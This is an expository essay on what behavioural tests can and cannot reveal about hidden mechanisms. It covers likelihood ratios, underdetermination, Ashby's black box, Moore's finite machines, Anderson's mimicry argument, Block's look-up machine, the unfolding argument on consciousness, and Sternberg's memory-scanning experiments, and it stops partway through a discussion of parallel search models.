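# Behavioural tests of hidden internal structure: what outputs can and cannot show about mechanisms

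## What it means to test for a mechanism one cannot see

A behavioural test of hidden structure is an attempt to learn how a system works from its outputs. The investigator sets the system's inputs or circumstances, records the outputs, and infers which parts and steps could have produced them. Neurologists do this when they infer brain damage from a patient's speech. Computer scientists do it with neural networks, programs whose workings come from training on data rather than from instructions somebody wrote. The inference is risky because different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. The degree of risk depends on the tests, the rival explanations, and what the investigator wants to know.

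### Two adding boxes

Suppose that two sealed boxes, each with a keypad and a display, add numbers. One uses the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying a one whenever a column comes to ten or more. The other holds a table of the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and displays a rough guess for anything longer. When adding two-digit numbers, each box is right 99% of the time. When adding three-digit numbers, the rule box is right 95% of the time and the table box 5%. A tester receives one box without knowing which it is.

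The *mechanism* of a box is the set of internal parts and steps by which it turns inputs into outputs, here either carrying or looking up. Philosophers have defined the word in several ways. Glennan (1996) defined a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact according to causal laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* treats as arguably the earliest definition. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. On either definition, even a complete record of questions and answers does not describe a mechanism. A *behavioural test* yields only such a record, because the tester types in a sum and notes the answer, and perhaps how long it took, without opening the box.

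Suppose the tester types 34 + 58 and the display shows 92. The probability of a right answer was 0.99 whether the box contains the rule or the table. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 1, so the result favours neither hypothesis. A thousand more right answers to two-digit sums would leave it at 1, but three-digit sums could change it.

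| Result | Probability if rule | Probability if table | Likelihood ratio, rule to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a two-digit sum | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Wrong on a two-digit sum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Right on a three-digit sum | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Wrong on a three-digit sum | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1/19 |
| Right on two independent three-digit sums | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |

A *discriminating test* is one whose possible results have different probabilities under the rival hypotheses. If the tester records only "right" or "wrong", any three-digit sum is a discriminating test for these boxes, but no two-digit sum is. The word "independent" is needed in the last row because repeating a sum may add no evidence. If the table box guesses 347 + 586 correctly and always gives the same guess for that sum, typing it again adds nothing.

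This arithmetic rests on the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The absolute size of the probabilities does not matter. A result with a probability of 1.9% under the rule and 0.1% under the table would be just as good evidence as the right answer above, since the ratio is again 19. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law.

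To turn a likelihood ratio into the probability that the box contains the rule, the tester also needs the odds before the test. If the shops sell a hundred table boxes for every rule box, the odds of a rule start at 1 to 100. Each right three-digit answer multiplies them by 19. After one, they are 19 to 100, so the table is still more likely. After two, they are 361 to 100, a probability of about 78% for the rule. Statisticians known as likelihoodists think researchers should report only the ratio and leave the starting odds to each reader. They also require hypotheses to assign definite probabilities to the results. "The box uses some shortcut" assigns none, so a tester who suspects a shortcut has to work out what it would do with three-digit sums before any answer can count for or against it.

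*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested the hypothesis that large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, add from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. It found that the models' performance on sums of several numbers matched the limits this hypothesis predicts. By contrast, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication builds an explicit internal representation of the carry when given a suitable format.

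### Three claims of sameness

Someone who reports that two boxes "do the same thing" may mean any of three things: that they gave the same outputs on the tests somebody ran, that they would give the same outputs on every possible input, or that they have the same mechanism. (For boxes that sometimes err, "the same outputs" means the same probabilities of each output.)

The rule box and the table box may have matching scores on a thousand two-digit sums but may still differ on a three-digit sum. Suppose the keypad takes at most three digits, and an engineer enlarges the table to cover all million pairs of numbers that anyone can enter, with the same kinds of errors as the rule box, at the same rates. The boxes then match on every possible input, but the rule box still adds by carrying digits and the table box still looks up the answer. Two rule boxes from one production line also match on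 every input, because they have the same mechanism.

Two mechanisms are *observationally equivalent* when they give the same outputs in every test of a stated kind. The kind has to be stated because mechanisms that match in one kind of test may differ when the tester records more. Suppose two boxes give the same sums, but one adds digit by digit and carries, while the other looks up each sum in a table. The first may take longer for 999 + 999 than for 111 + 111, while the second may take the same time for both. The tester could then tell them apart by timing them, but not by comparing their answers.

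Testers extrapolate from the tests they have run to behaviour on every possible input, and more varied tests make that extrapolation safer. But more tests of the same kind do not help them infer the mechanism from behaviour on every possible input. That inference requires another kind of observation, or some other reason to prefer one mechanism over another.

### Underdetermination of theory by evidence

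Philosophers of science call this general problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence may not be enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it doesn't settle whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could resolve it, and permanent if no possible evidence could. Two-digit sums leave the choice between the original two boxes transiently underdetermined, while the choice between the million-entry table and the rule is permanently underdetermined by sums, although opening the box could settle it.

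A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. If the adding box gives a wrong answer, the hypothesis about its carrying rule may be wrong, or a key may be sticking.

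A theory that nobody has yet considered might have made the same successful predictions. Two right answers favour the rule over the table by 361 to 1, but they do not favour the rule over a box that adds by counting up one at a time and is also right 95% of the time. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from history that this is the usual situation in science. For example, the evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics in its day also supported later theories that no one had yet conceived. A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses the tester has thought of, and on Stanford's view those probably don't include every theory that fits the evidence.

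Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any theory little more than speculation, based on an impoverished account of induction. Other critics want to see an actual rival before they give up a good theory. This objection is weaker for sealed boxes than for most of physics, because a large enough lookup table is an obvious rival for any finite range of inputs. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin give a stronger reply, that two theories with identical consequences can still differ in how well the rest of our knowledge supports them. For example, a tester who knows that the box has room for only ten thousand entries can rule out a million-entry table without testing another sum.

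### Ashby's black box

The sealed box comes from electrical engineering, and the classic account of it is W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. An engineer receives a box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Ashby asked which properties of the contents can be discovered and which cannot. He mentions a secret bomb-sight that became defective, which somebody had to either send back for repair or scrap, without opening it to decide. The engineer obtains only a *protocol*, a dated list of input and output states. Ashby concluded that, for given inputs and outputs, everything one can learn from the box is a re-coding of that list. In current terms, a property of a mechanism is *identifiable* if unlimited data from the permitted observations would determine it.

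One of his exercises is to tell apart two boxes that look identical and have lost their labels. Each has an input *a*, which the tester sets, and displays a number *x*. At every step, box I replaces *x* with *x* + 1 − *a*, and box II replaces it with (1 + *a*)*x* − 2 + *a*. If the tester sets *a* to 1 while the display stands at 1, both boxes show 1 forever, and the tester can't distinguish them however long he waits. If the tester sets *a* to 0, box I goes up by one at each step and box II goes down by two, so the tester can tell them apart after a single step.

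Other pairs of machines offer no such setting. Ashby describes a heavy wheel driven through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If their values are suitably matched and both systems start from rest, any sequence of inputs produces the same readings on both output dials. He wrote that if the middle of each machine were covered, an infinite number of tests would not distinguish them. He drew the same conclusion from relay circuits, where indefinitely many wirings produce the same behaviour: "The behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely." Automata theorists, who study abstract machines, have proved general results of this kind.

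Ashby added two cautions that still apply. First, what counts as the mechanism depends on which inputs and outputs the investigator has chosen. A radio set has one diagram of connections for someone who tests it electrically and another for someone who pushes and pulls at its parts. Second, some tests cannot be repeated. An enemy mine may explode under investigation, and an animal that learns does not return to its untrained state. A psychologist can use a fresh animal, but only if the question is about the species rather than that individual.

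### Experiments, simulations and what they stand for

In an *experiment*, an investigator sets or changes the circumstances of a real system and observes what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) discusses several competing definitions of *simulation*. Stephan Hartmann defines it as the imitation of one process by another. Some philosophers find this too narrow because it excludes simulations that imitate a system's structure rather than its changes over time. In the narrowest sense, a computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model.

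In both methods, the thing examined often stands in for something else. The *study system* is what the investigator examines, and the *target system* is what the investigator wants to draw a conclusion about. If the tester cares only about the box on the bench, that box is both. If the tester wants to know about ten thousand boxes of the same model, the box on the bench is a sample, and the tester needs some reason to think the others resemble it. If the tester writes a program to imitate the boxes, the program is the study system, and the tester has to decide whether it will add by carrying or by looking up answers in a table. Someone who types sums into a calculator program to learn about that program is doing an experiment, not a simulation, even though the study runs on a computer.

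Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, discusses a physics experiment that raises both questions about a hidden mechanism, what it does and how it is built. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden shot alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at gold foil a few atoms thick to learn how the foil deflects them. Physicists knew that atoms contain positive charge but not how it is distributed, which affects the deflection. Geiger and Marsden did not need to know the distribution, because the real atoms in the foil would deflect the particles according to their actual structure. They answered their question by observing that a few particles bounced almost straight back.

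In 1911, Ernest Rutherford argued that the atom has a small, dense nucleus, based on scattering experiments in which some alpha particles bounced back. The results did not settle the matter at once, because J. J. Thomson's rival model, in which positive charge was spread evenly through the atom, could also explain those particles if atoms were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured their radius. Rutherford then derived further predictions from his model and tested them.

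The question of which mechanism is inside is therefore separate from the question of whether one can learn what one wants without knowing, and the same data may answer only one of them. The philosopher Francesco Guala calls what Geiger and Marsden did *blackboxing*, by which he means letting an unknown mechanism operate in an experiment without having to model it. A shopkeeper whose bills never go past two digits can do the same, because the box gets one sum in a hundred wrong whichever mechanism it contains. Once the bills reach three digits, the shopkeeper can no longer rely on that error rate and must either test the box on larger sums or find out how it adds.

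## The view that outputs cannot decide between mechanisms

Ashby showed that a wheel and an electrical circuit can give the same results in every test of their dials. Others have gone further and argued that for any system, one can describe a quite different mechanism that would produce the same outputs. The main arguments come from the mathematics of simple machines, the psychology of mental images, the philosophy of intelligence and the science of consciousness. Each includes a way to construct a rival mechanism, and critics mostly question whether there is reason to take that rival seriously.

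### Moore's experiments on finite machines

In 1956, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore published a paper on what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He called his tests *Gedanken-experiments*, a term for thought experiments that he borrowed from physics.

Moore's machines have a finite number of states. A *state* is a condition of the machine that, together with later inputs, determines everything the machine will output. A *transition* takes the machine from one state to the next when an input arrives. Each state has one *output*, which the experimenter sees whenever the machine is in that state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes such a machine by a transition table Δ and an output function F. If the machine is in state *s* and receives the input σ, it moves to state Δ(*s*, σ) and shows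 the output F(Δ(*s*, σ)). Several states may show the same output, so the experimenter cannot always tell the state from the current output.

Consider a box with a lamp and two buttons.

| State | Lamp | Left button leads to | Right button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | off | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | off | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the tester has this table, sees that the lamp is off, and wants to know whether the box is in state 1, 2 or 3. Every pair of states has a test that distinguishes them. Pressing the right button distinguishes 1 from 2, pressing the left distinguishes 1 from 3, and pressing either distinguishes 2 from 3. Yet if the box is in state 1, no sequence of presses will establish that. If the tester presses left first, the lamp comes on, as it would have from state 2. The box then stays in state 4, so no later press can show whether it began in state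 1 or state 2. Pressing right first makes states 1 and 3 indistinguishable in the same way.

Pressing either button destroys the evidence that pressing the other would have given. This has interested physicists, and Calude and colleagues report that some have proposed such machines as a model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A tester with a second box in the same state could avoid the problem by pressing left on one and right on the other, but many real systems exist in only one copy.

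This tester had the table, but more often the table is what the tester wants to find out, and then a second result of Moore's applies. Suppose a box has one button, and its lamp has stayed off through 1,000 presses. The simplest machine with that record has a single state, in which the lamp is always off. But a machine with 1,002 states could have the same record by counting the presses and turning the lamp on only at the 1,001st. Moore proved that after any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from it.

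A tester who knows how large the box can be is better off, because the size limits how many presses are needed to tell two states apart. We can pool the states of two machines, N in total, and group them by what the lamp shows. We then split any group whose members lead, on the same button, to different groups, and repeat. Each round of splitting corresponds to one more press. A round either adds at least one group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, later rounds change nothing either. There are at least two groups to begin with and never more than N, so at most N − 2 rounds can add a group. If two states ever produce different outputs under the same presses, they therefore do so within N − 2 presses. For the one-state machine and the counting machine, N is 1,003, so 1,001 presses are enough.

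But the guarantee may be of little practical use. There is only one sequence of 1,001 presses to try if the box has one button, but there are 2 to the power of 1,001 if it has two, and the tester has to return the box to its starting state before each one.

Even when outputs cannot identify the machine in the box, they determine the smallest machine that would produce them. The Myhill–Nerode construction, named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode, finds this machine by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging works because equivalent states show the same output and any input takes them to equivalent states, so each merged state has one output and one next state for each input. Calude and colleagues proved that no machine with the same behaviour has fewer states, and that any other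 machine of that size with the same behaviour differs only in the names of its states.

Their simplest example is a pair of machines that accept one input and always show 0. The first has a single state and never leaves it. The second has two states and stays in whichever one it starts in. No experiment can distinguish the two states or the two machines, and the construction turns the second machine into the first. Calude and colleagues also draw two ten-state machines that behave identically, although no mapping of either machine's states onto the other's preserves the transitions.

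An investigator who only wants to predict outputs loses nothing by merging duplicate states. But a flight computer with a backup circuit and one without it would count as the same machine in any set of tests that never makes the main circuit fail, and an engineer would want to know which one is in the aircraft. The smallest machine is also only a diagram of states and does not describe any parts. As Ashby found with his relays, many different wirings can carry out the same diagram. The rule box and the box with a million stored sums, for example, have the same smallest machine if one ignores their errors.

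### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people have in their heads when they picture something. Some held that the mind stores visual information in a format much like a picture. Others held that it stores everything, seen or heard, as *propositions*, which are abstract statements that are true or false and follow explicit rules of construction. "The knight attacks the king" and its French translation are different sentences that express the same proposition.

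The best evidence for pictures came from experiments on mental rotation. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two figures, shown at different angles, were identical or mirror images. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the figures, as if they were turning one of them in their minds at a steady speed.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural evidence could settle the dispute over how mental images are represented. A representation on its own predicts almost nothing. A theory must also specify the processes that create the representation, change it and turn it into a response, so an experiment tests the representation and the processes together. Anderson then showed how a change in the processes can offset a change in the representation, leaving the predicted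 behaviour the same.

He divided a theory's processes into three. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response. In the simplest case, the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, and let *f* be a function that translates each representation of the first kind into one of the second, with *f*⁻¹ translating back. The rival's processes are:

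- E\*(S) = *f*(E(S)): encode the stimulus in the second format.
- T\* = *f* · T · *f*⁻¹: translate back into the first format, transform, and translate into the second again.
- D\* = D · *f*⁻¹: translate back into the first format and respond.

When the three are run in order, each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, and the response is D(T(E(S))), as before. This is called *mimicry*: one model exactly reproduces another's predictions through a different mechanism.

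For example, suppose one box stores numbers in decimal and its rival stores them in binary, so that *f* turns 5 into 101. When the decimal box adds 3 to 5, the binary box can turn 101 back into 5, add 3 to get 8, and turn 8 into 1000. It would be simpler for the binary box to add 11 to 101 directly, which also gives 1000. Anderson noted that his recipe likewise proves only that some mimicking process exists, and that there may be a much simpler one.

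For the proof to work, the translation must be one-to-one, so that no two representations become the same, and both the translation and its inverse must be computable. The rival must also preserve every distinction between stimuli that the original preserves. For example, a format that records the shapes of letters but not their colours cannot mimic one that records both, if people respond to the colours. Anderson thought pictures and propositions met these conditions, because psychologists on both sides accepted that propositions could express all the information in a picture.

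Anderson also argued that the mimic could match the original's reaction times. It goes through one step for every step of the original, so the times will match if corresponding steps take equally long. The translations may give the mimic more work at each step, so Anderson had to assume that it works faster. Knowledge of the brain might have ruled out that assumption, but he thought nobody knew enough about the brain to do so.

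Anderson's worked example was an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Shepard showed people a tilted letter, such as R, and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of ones and zeros, turns it by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter: the lines it consists of, their lengths, the angles between them, and the angle of each important point from the letter's axis. Turning the letter changes only the last set of angles, so the propositional model can change those numbers a little at each step without translating the list into a grid and back. Both models then take longer for letters further from upright. A computer could change the numbers in one go, but Anderson argued that changing them in small, slow steps is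 no more arbitrary than turning a picture that way.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. Anderson's proof does require such a function. If one format blurs fine detail halfway through a task and the other keeps it, no such function exists, and the two theories may predict different mistakes. Hayes-Roth held that differences in representation can change performance in kind, and that picture-like models seem to differ from propositional ones in this way. He also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credence just because it can account for data that supported an image model. Anderson had stated openly that his proof required an invertible function, so the dispute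 is about how many serious theories meet that condition.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, accepted that one can always adjust a process to suit a representation, but thought Anderson had drawn the wrong lesson. Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, argued that a mechanism introduced to explain one finding must help explain others too, or scientists will rightly dismiss it as ad hoc. Physicists could also trade mass against force and still predict a limited set of results correctly, but they would lose generality and explanatory power. In Pylyshyn's view, psychology is no worse off than any other science that infers the best available explanation.

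Pylyshyn backed this up with two experiments. If people turn a whole image in their minds before comparing it with something, a harder comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle, so the apparent speed of rotation should stay the same. Pylyshyn showed people a simple line figure next to a second figure, tilted by up to 105 degrees, and asked whether the second was part of the first. In the first experiment, 13 people did 512 trials each after practice. Across both experiments, the apparent speed varied with practice, the figure and the comparison. It was faster when the second figure was a "good" part of the first, meaning one that stands out naturally. Pylyshyn concluded that people work through the image piece by piece rather than rotating it as a whole.

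This is good evidence, from behaviour alone, against rotation of the whole image. It is still consistent with Anderson's argument, because Anderson had pointed out that experiments can prove a model wrong along with all its mimics. A model that turns images as a whole fails Pylyshyn's test, and so does any propositional model that makes exactly the same predictions. People might still be working piece by piece, on either a picture or a list of propositions.

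Anderson thought that considerations beyond behaviour could help. The obvious one was physiology, since an observer who could watch the brain working on a picture would have an answer. But nobody had observed this, and the indirect evidence was weak. For example, psychologists had found that the right half of the brain does better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. That would follow if the right half stored pictures, but also if both halves used propositions and the right half held the procedures for spatial tasks.

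Anderson thought psychologists could use simplicity and efficiency to decide how many formats there are, but not what they are like. If the same laws govern memory for words and for pictures, one format is the simpler theory. His experiments suggested a single format, because verbal and pictorial material interfered with each other and followed similar rules. But on grounds of efficiency, he expected the mind to have three formats, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He drew an analogy with the programming language LISP, which originally stored everything in lists. Its developers later added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some work.

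Some mimicking theories are also hard to believe because they make the mind inefficient. Cooper had evidence that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but are slower with complicated verbal material. A theory with a single format could reproduce this result only by supposing that the mind could process words faster but does not. Anderson called that "outrageously inefficient". If psychologists may use such judgements, behavioural data can rule out more theories than his theorem alone suggests.

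He still wanted psychologists to build one model that predicts a wide range of behaviour, and not to worry that other models might do equally well. He noted that psychologists also could not decide whether the mind does certain tasks one after another or all at once, and that physicists had made progress while treating light as both waves and particles.

### Block's conversing machine

Anderson's mimic does as much thinking as the original, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block described one that does none. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block first improved the definition so that a system counts as intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone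 might type.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers records every conversation in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

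The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thought it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a doctrine he called *psychologism*.

One objection is that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it. He compared his own machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to be a genius until you learn his method. Another objection is that the judge could ask about the latest news. The programmers could get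 around that by having the machine imitate someone who has been on a desert island for 25 years.

Block also extended the argument beyond typing. If an intelligent being's eyes delivered a series of pictures made of black and white dots, it could see only a finite number of different things in an hour. In principle, programmers could list all of them and store a suitable movement for each.

The obvious difficulty is size, and Block foresaw that readers would find his use of "in principle" strange. If the judge types 30 messages in the hour and has only 1,000 messages worth typing each time, a machine that stores one reply for every possible course of the conversation needs more than 10⁹⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

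Block's machine may be enough to refute a definition of intelligence even if nobody could build it, because such a definition is supposed to cover every possible case. Whether the machine could be built matters much more to a tester who wants to know what is inside a particular box. A machine with room for 10²⁰ replies could cover every conversation up to the sixth message but not the seventh. If a box of that capacity still answers sensibly after 30 freely chosen messages, the tester can be confident that it is not just looking up stored conversations. It could still work in many other ways, such as by combining stored replies with simple rules for adapting them.

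Block pointed out that programmers could prepare a machine for a test of any given length, but they have to know the length first. A judge who keeps typing after the allotted time will reach the end of every recorded conversation. Moore's counting machine has the same weakness, because it can match the record of a thousand presses only if its designer knew to delay its change in behaviour until after the thousandth press.

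### The unfolding argument

The most recent of the four arguments concerns consciousness. Some theories tie it to how the parts of a system affect one another, which their critics call its *causal structure*. A *feedforward* network passes signals in one direction, from input to output. A *recurrent* network has loops, so a unit's output can later affect that same unit. According to recurrent processing theory, seeing becomes conscious when signals from later stages of the visual system return to earlier ones. In integrated information theory, a quantity called φ is calculated from a system's causal structure, and the system is conscious only if φ is above zero, which it never is in a feedforward network.

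Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argued that experiments cannot support such theories. They start from the claim that a feedforward network can do whatever a recurrent one does. A recurrent unit can add up a list of numbers by feeding its running total back into itself. Three feedforward units in a row can do the same for a list of three numbers if each adds one number to the total it receives and passes the result on. A list of a thousand numbers would need a thousand units. More generally, mathematicians have proved that both kinds of network can approximate any input–output function as closely as one likes. Replacing a recurrent network with an equivalent feedforward one is called *unfolding*.

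The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these depend on what people report.
2. For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input–output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the connection between the two is what they want to discover.

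Doerig and colleagues therefore conclude that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific. The theories are false if their supporters accept that an unfolded network can be conscious. If the supporters insist that it is not conscious, the theories are unscientific, because no experiment can show whether the supporters are right.

Suppose that surgeons could replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming nerve impulses into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so the patient would still say that the rain sounds like music, and every experiment on hearing would give the same results. Yet recurrent processing theory implies that the patient would no longer hear anything consciously.

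One can also raise φ without changing the outputs. Doerig and colleagues do this by inserting a recurrent device with a high φ into a feedforward network and adding feedforward layers that undo its effect on the signal. This is similar to Anderson's trick of following a translation with its inverse. They argue that, by choosing the device, one could build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

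They concede that unfolded networks usually need many more neurons. They think brains are recurrent because a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy. They accept that φ may be a useful sign of consciousness in people, because the awake brain needs to combine information efficiently, but they deny that consciousness consists in φ. As a practical example, they cite feedforward and recurrent networks that both play Atari video games better than people do. This example is weaker than the theorem, since two networks can reach similar scores while playing differently.

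Critics have mostly attacked the premises about measurement. The third premise includes an exception for measurements of internal workings, and anyone who opens the two systems can see which one has loops. Under the fourth premise, researchers can't use that observation as a test of consciousness, but critics think this is too strict. Researchers could disrupt recurrent signals in a volunteer's brain with a magnetic pulse and ask what the volunteer saw. They could run the experiment and understand the answer without assuming that recurrence produces consciousness. Doerig and colleagues had already treated such pulses as another kind of input, to which an unfolded brain would respond with the same reports. The critics reply that nobody has an unfolded brain. They would rather test theories on people, whose brains are alike and who each know from their own case what it is to be conscious, and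 leave strange machines for later.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, three of the original authors, responded to this appeal to people's own experience in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022). They argued that science cannot use experience on its own as a foundation, because researchers can measure it only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They added that integrated information theory undermines itself. If φ can change while all reports stay the same, then consciousness as the theory defines it has no effect on what people say. Nobody could then trust reports of experience, including those on which the theory's own axioms rest.

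This answer is strong against someone who wants to rely on private experience alone. It is weaker as an argument that experiments on human brains are useless, because those experiments combine reports with internal measurements. The dispute also mixes two questions that are easier to handle separately: whether a network is recurrent, and whether recurrence makes a system conscious. Looking inside the network can answer the first even if its outputs do not, but a complete wiring diagram would not answer the second.

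Another criticism is that the argument proves too much. Doerig and colleagues exempt theories that define consciousness by what a system does, such as global workspace theory. On that theory, information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many processes at once, which a feedforward network can also do. But a look-up table like Block's could produce the same reports without making information available to other processes. Critics say that if matching outputs prevent science from testing for loops, they should also prevent it from testing for workspaces. Defenders reply that if a workspace is defined by its function, a table with the same outputs would have one too. But then it is hard to say how such a theory differs from one about behaviour alone.

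### What the four arguments assume

Moore, Block, and Doerig and colleagues all assume unlimited resources, whether states, stored replies or neurons. Anderson assumes a free choice of process, including how fast it runs. Timing plays a different role in each argument.

| Argument | Resources | Choice of process | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's larger machine | No limit on the number of states | Any table of transitions | Counts steps, not seconds |
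| Anderson's mimicry | Enough speed to make up for extra work | Free, provided that it is computable | Matched by adjusting the speed of each step |
| Block's look-up machine | No limit on storage | Look-up only | Left out, since only the typed words count |
| Unfolding | No limit on the number of neurons | Any feedforward wiring | Matched only if the larger network keeps pace |

Block's machine would have to search more than 10⁹⁰ replies before the judge grew suspicious of the delay. The theorems behind unfolding guarantee that a feedforward network of some size can produce the right outputs, but not that a physical one could do so as quickly as a brain. A tester who knows the box's size, the speed of its parts and the time each answer took can therefore reject many of these rival mechanisms without opening the box.

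## The view that well-designed behavioural tests can decide

Many experimenters accept that some rival mechanism can match any given set of outputs, but think it may still be possible to find out which mechanism is at work. If two mechanisms give the same results in one experiment, someone may be able to design another in which their results differ. For example, psychologists have worked for sixty years on whether people checking for something on a short memorised list compare it with the items one at a time or all at once.

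### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) reported the best-known experiment on this question. Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed students one to six different digits in a row, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. Eight students did 144 test trials each and pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of them. With so few errors, accuracy could reveal little about how the students searched their memory, so Sternberg studied how long they took to respond.

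The average response time rose almost linearly with the number of digits in memory. Each extra digit added 37.9 ms to a base of 397.2 ms, so a response took about 435 ms with one digit and 625 ms with six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of digits in mind for many trials in a row, and the slope was almost the same, at 38.3 ms per digit.

Sternberg inferred that the search is *serial*, meaning that people compare the test digit with one remembered digit at a time. On this theory, the slope is the average time for one comparison, and the base is the time for everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. People would make 25 to 30 comparisons a second, about four times as fast as they can say digits silently. The students reported rehearsing the digits in their heads, but Sternberg concluded that this was probably a separate process that kept the list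 in memory.

He also inferred that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after a match. If people stopped at the match, they would make (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in a list of *s* digits, and *s* comparisons when it was not. The line for "yes" responses would then be half as steep as the line for "no" responses. For lists of two to six digits, the slopes differed by only 3.1 ms per digit, which was within the margin of error. Sternberg suggested that people might continue after a match because checking for one is slow, so it is quicker to check once at the end than after every comparison.

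The alternative is a *parallel* search, in which all the comparisons start together but may end at different times. Sternberg knew that a parallel search could also take longer with a longer list. If the person responds when the slowest comparison ends, and comparison times vary, a longer list is more likely to include a very slow one. But each extra digit should add less time than the one before. Suppose comparison times have an *exponential* distribution, meaning that a comparison is equally likely to end in the next millisecond however long it has been running. If the average comparison takes 100 ms, the average time for the slowest is 150 ms with two comparisons, 183 ms with three and 208 ms with four. Sternberg worked out the largest increase that any parallel search with independent comparison times could produce, and the students' times rose faster than that.

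### A parallel search with the same response times

Sternberg's calculation assumed that each comparison runs as fast with six digits in memory as with one. But people often slow down when they do several things at once. The American psychologist James Townsend was among those who noticed that a parallel search with limited capacity could also produce a straight line.

Suppose a person can complete *v* comparisons per second and divides this capacity equally among the digits still to be checked. With *n* digits left, each comparison runs at a rate of *v*/*n*. If durations are exponential, the probability that a particular comparison is still running after time *t* is e^(−*vt*/*n*). The probability that all *n* are still running is this number multiplied by itself *n* times:

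(e^(−*vt*/*n*))^*n* = e^(−*vt*)

The *n* cancels out, so the wait for the first comparison to end does not depend on how many are running. When it ends, the remaining digits share its capacity, and the wait for the next comparison to end has the same distribution. The time already spent makes no difference, because the time left in an exponential comparison has the same distribution however long it has been running.

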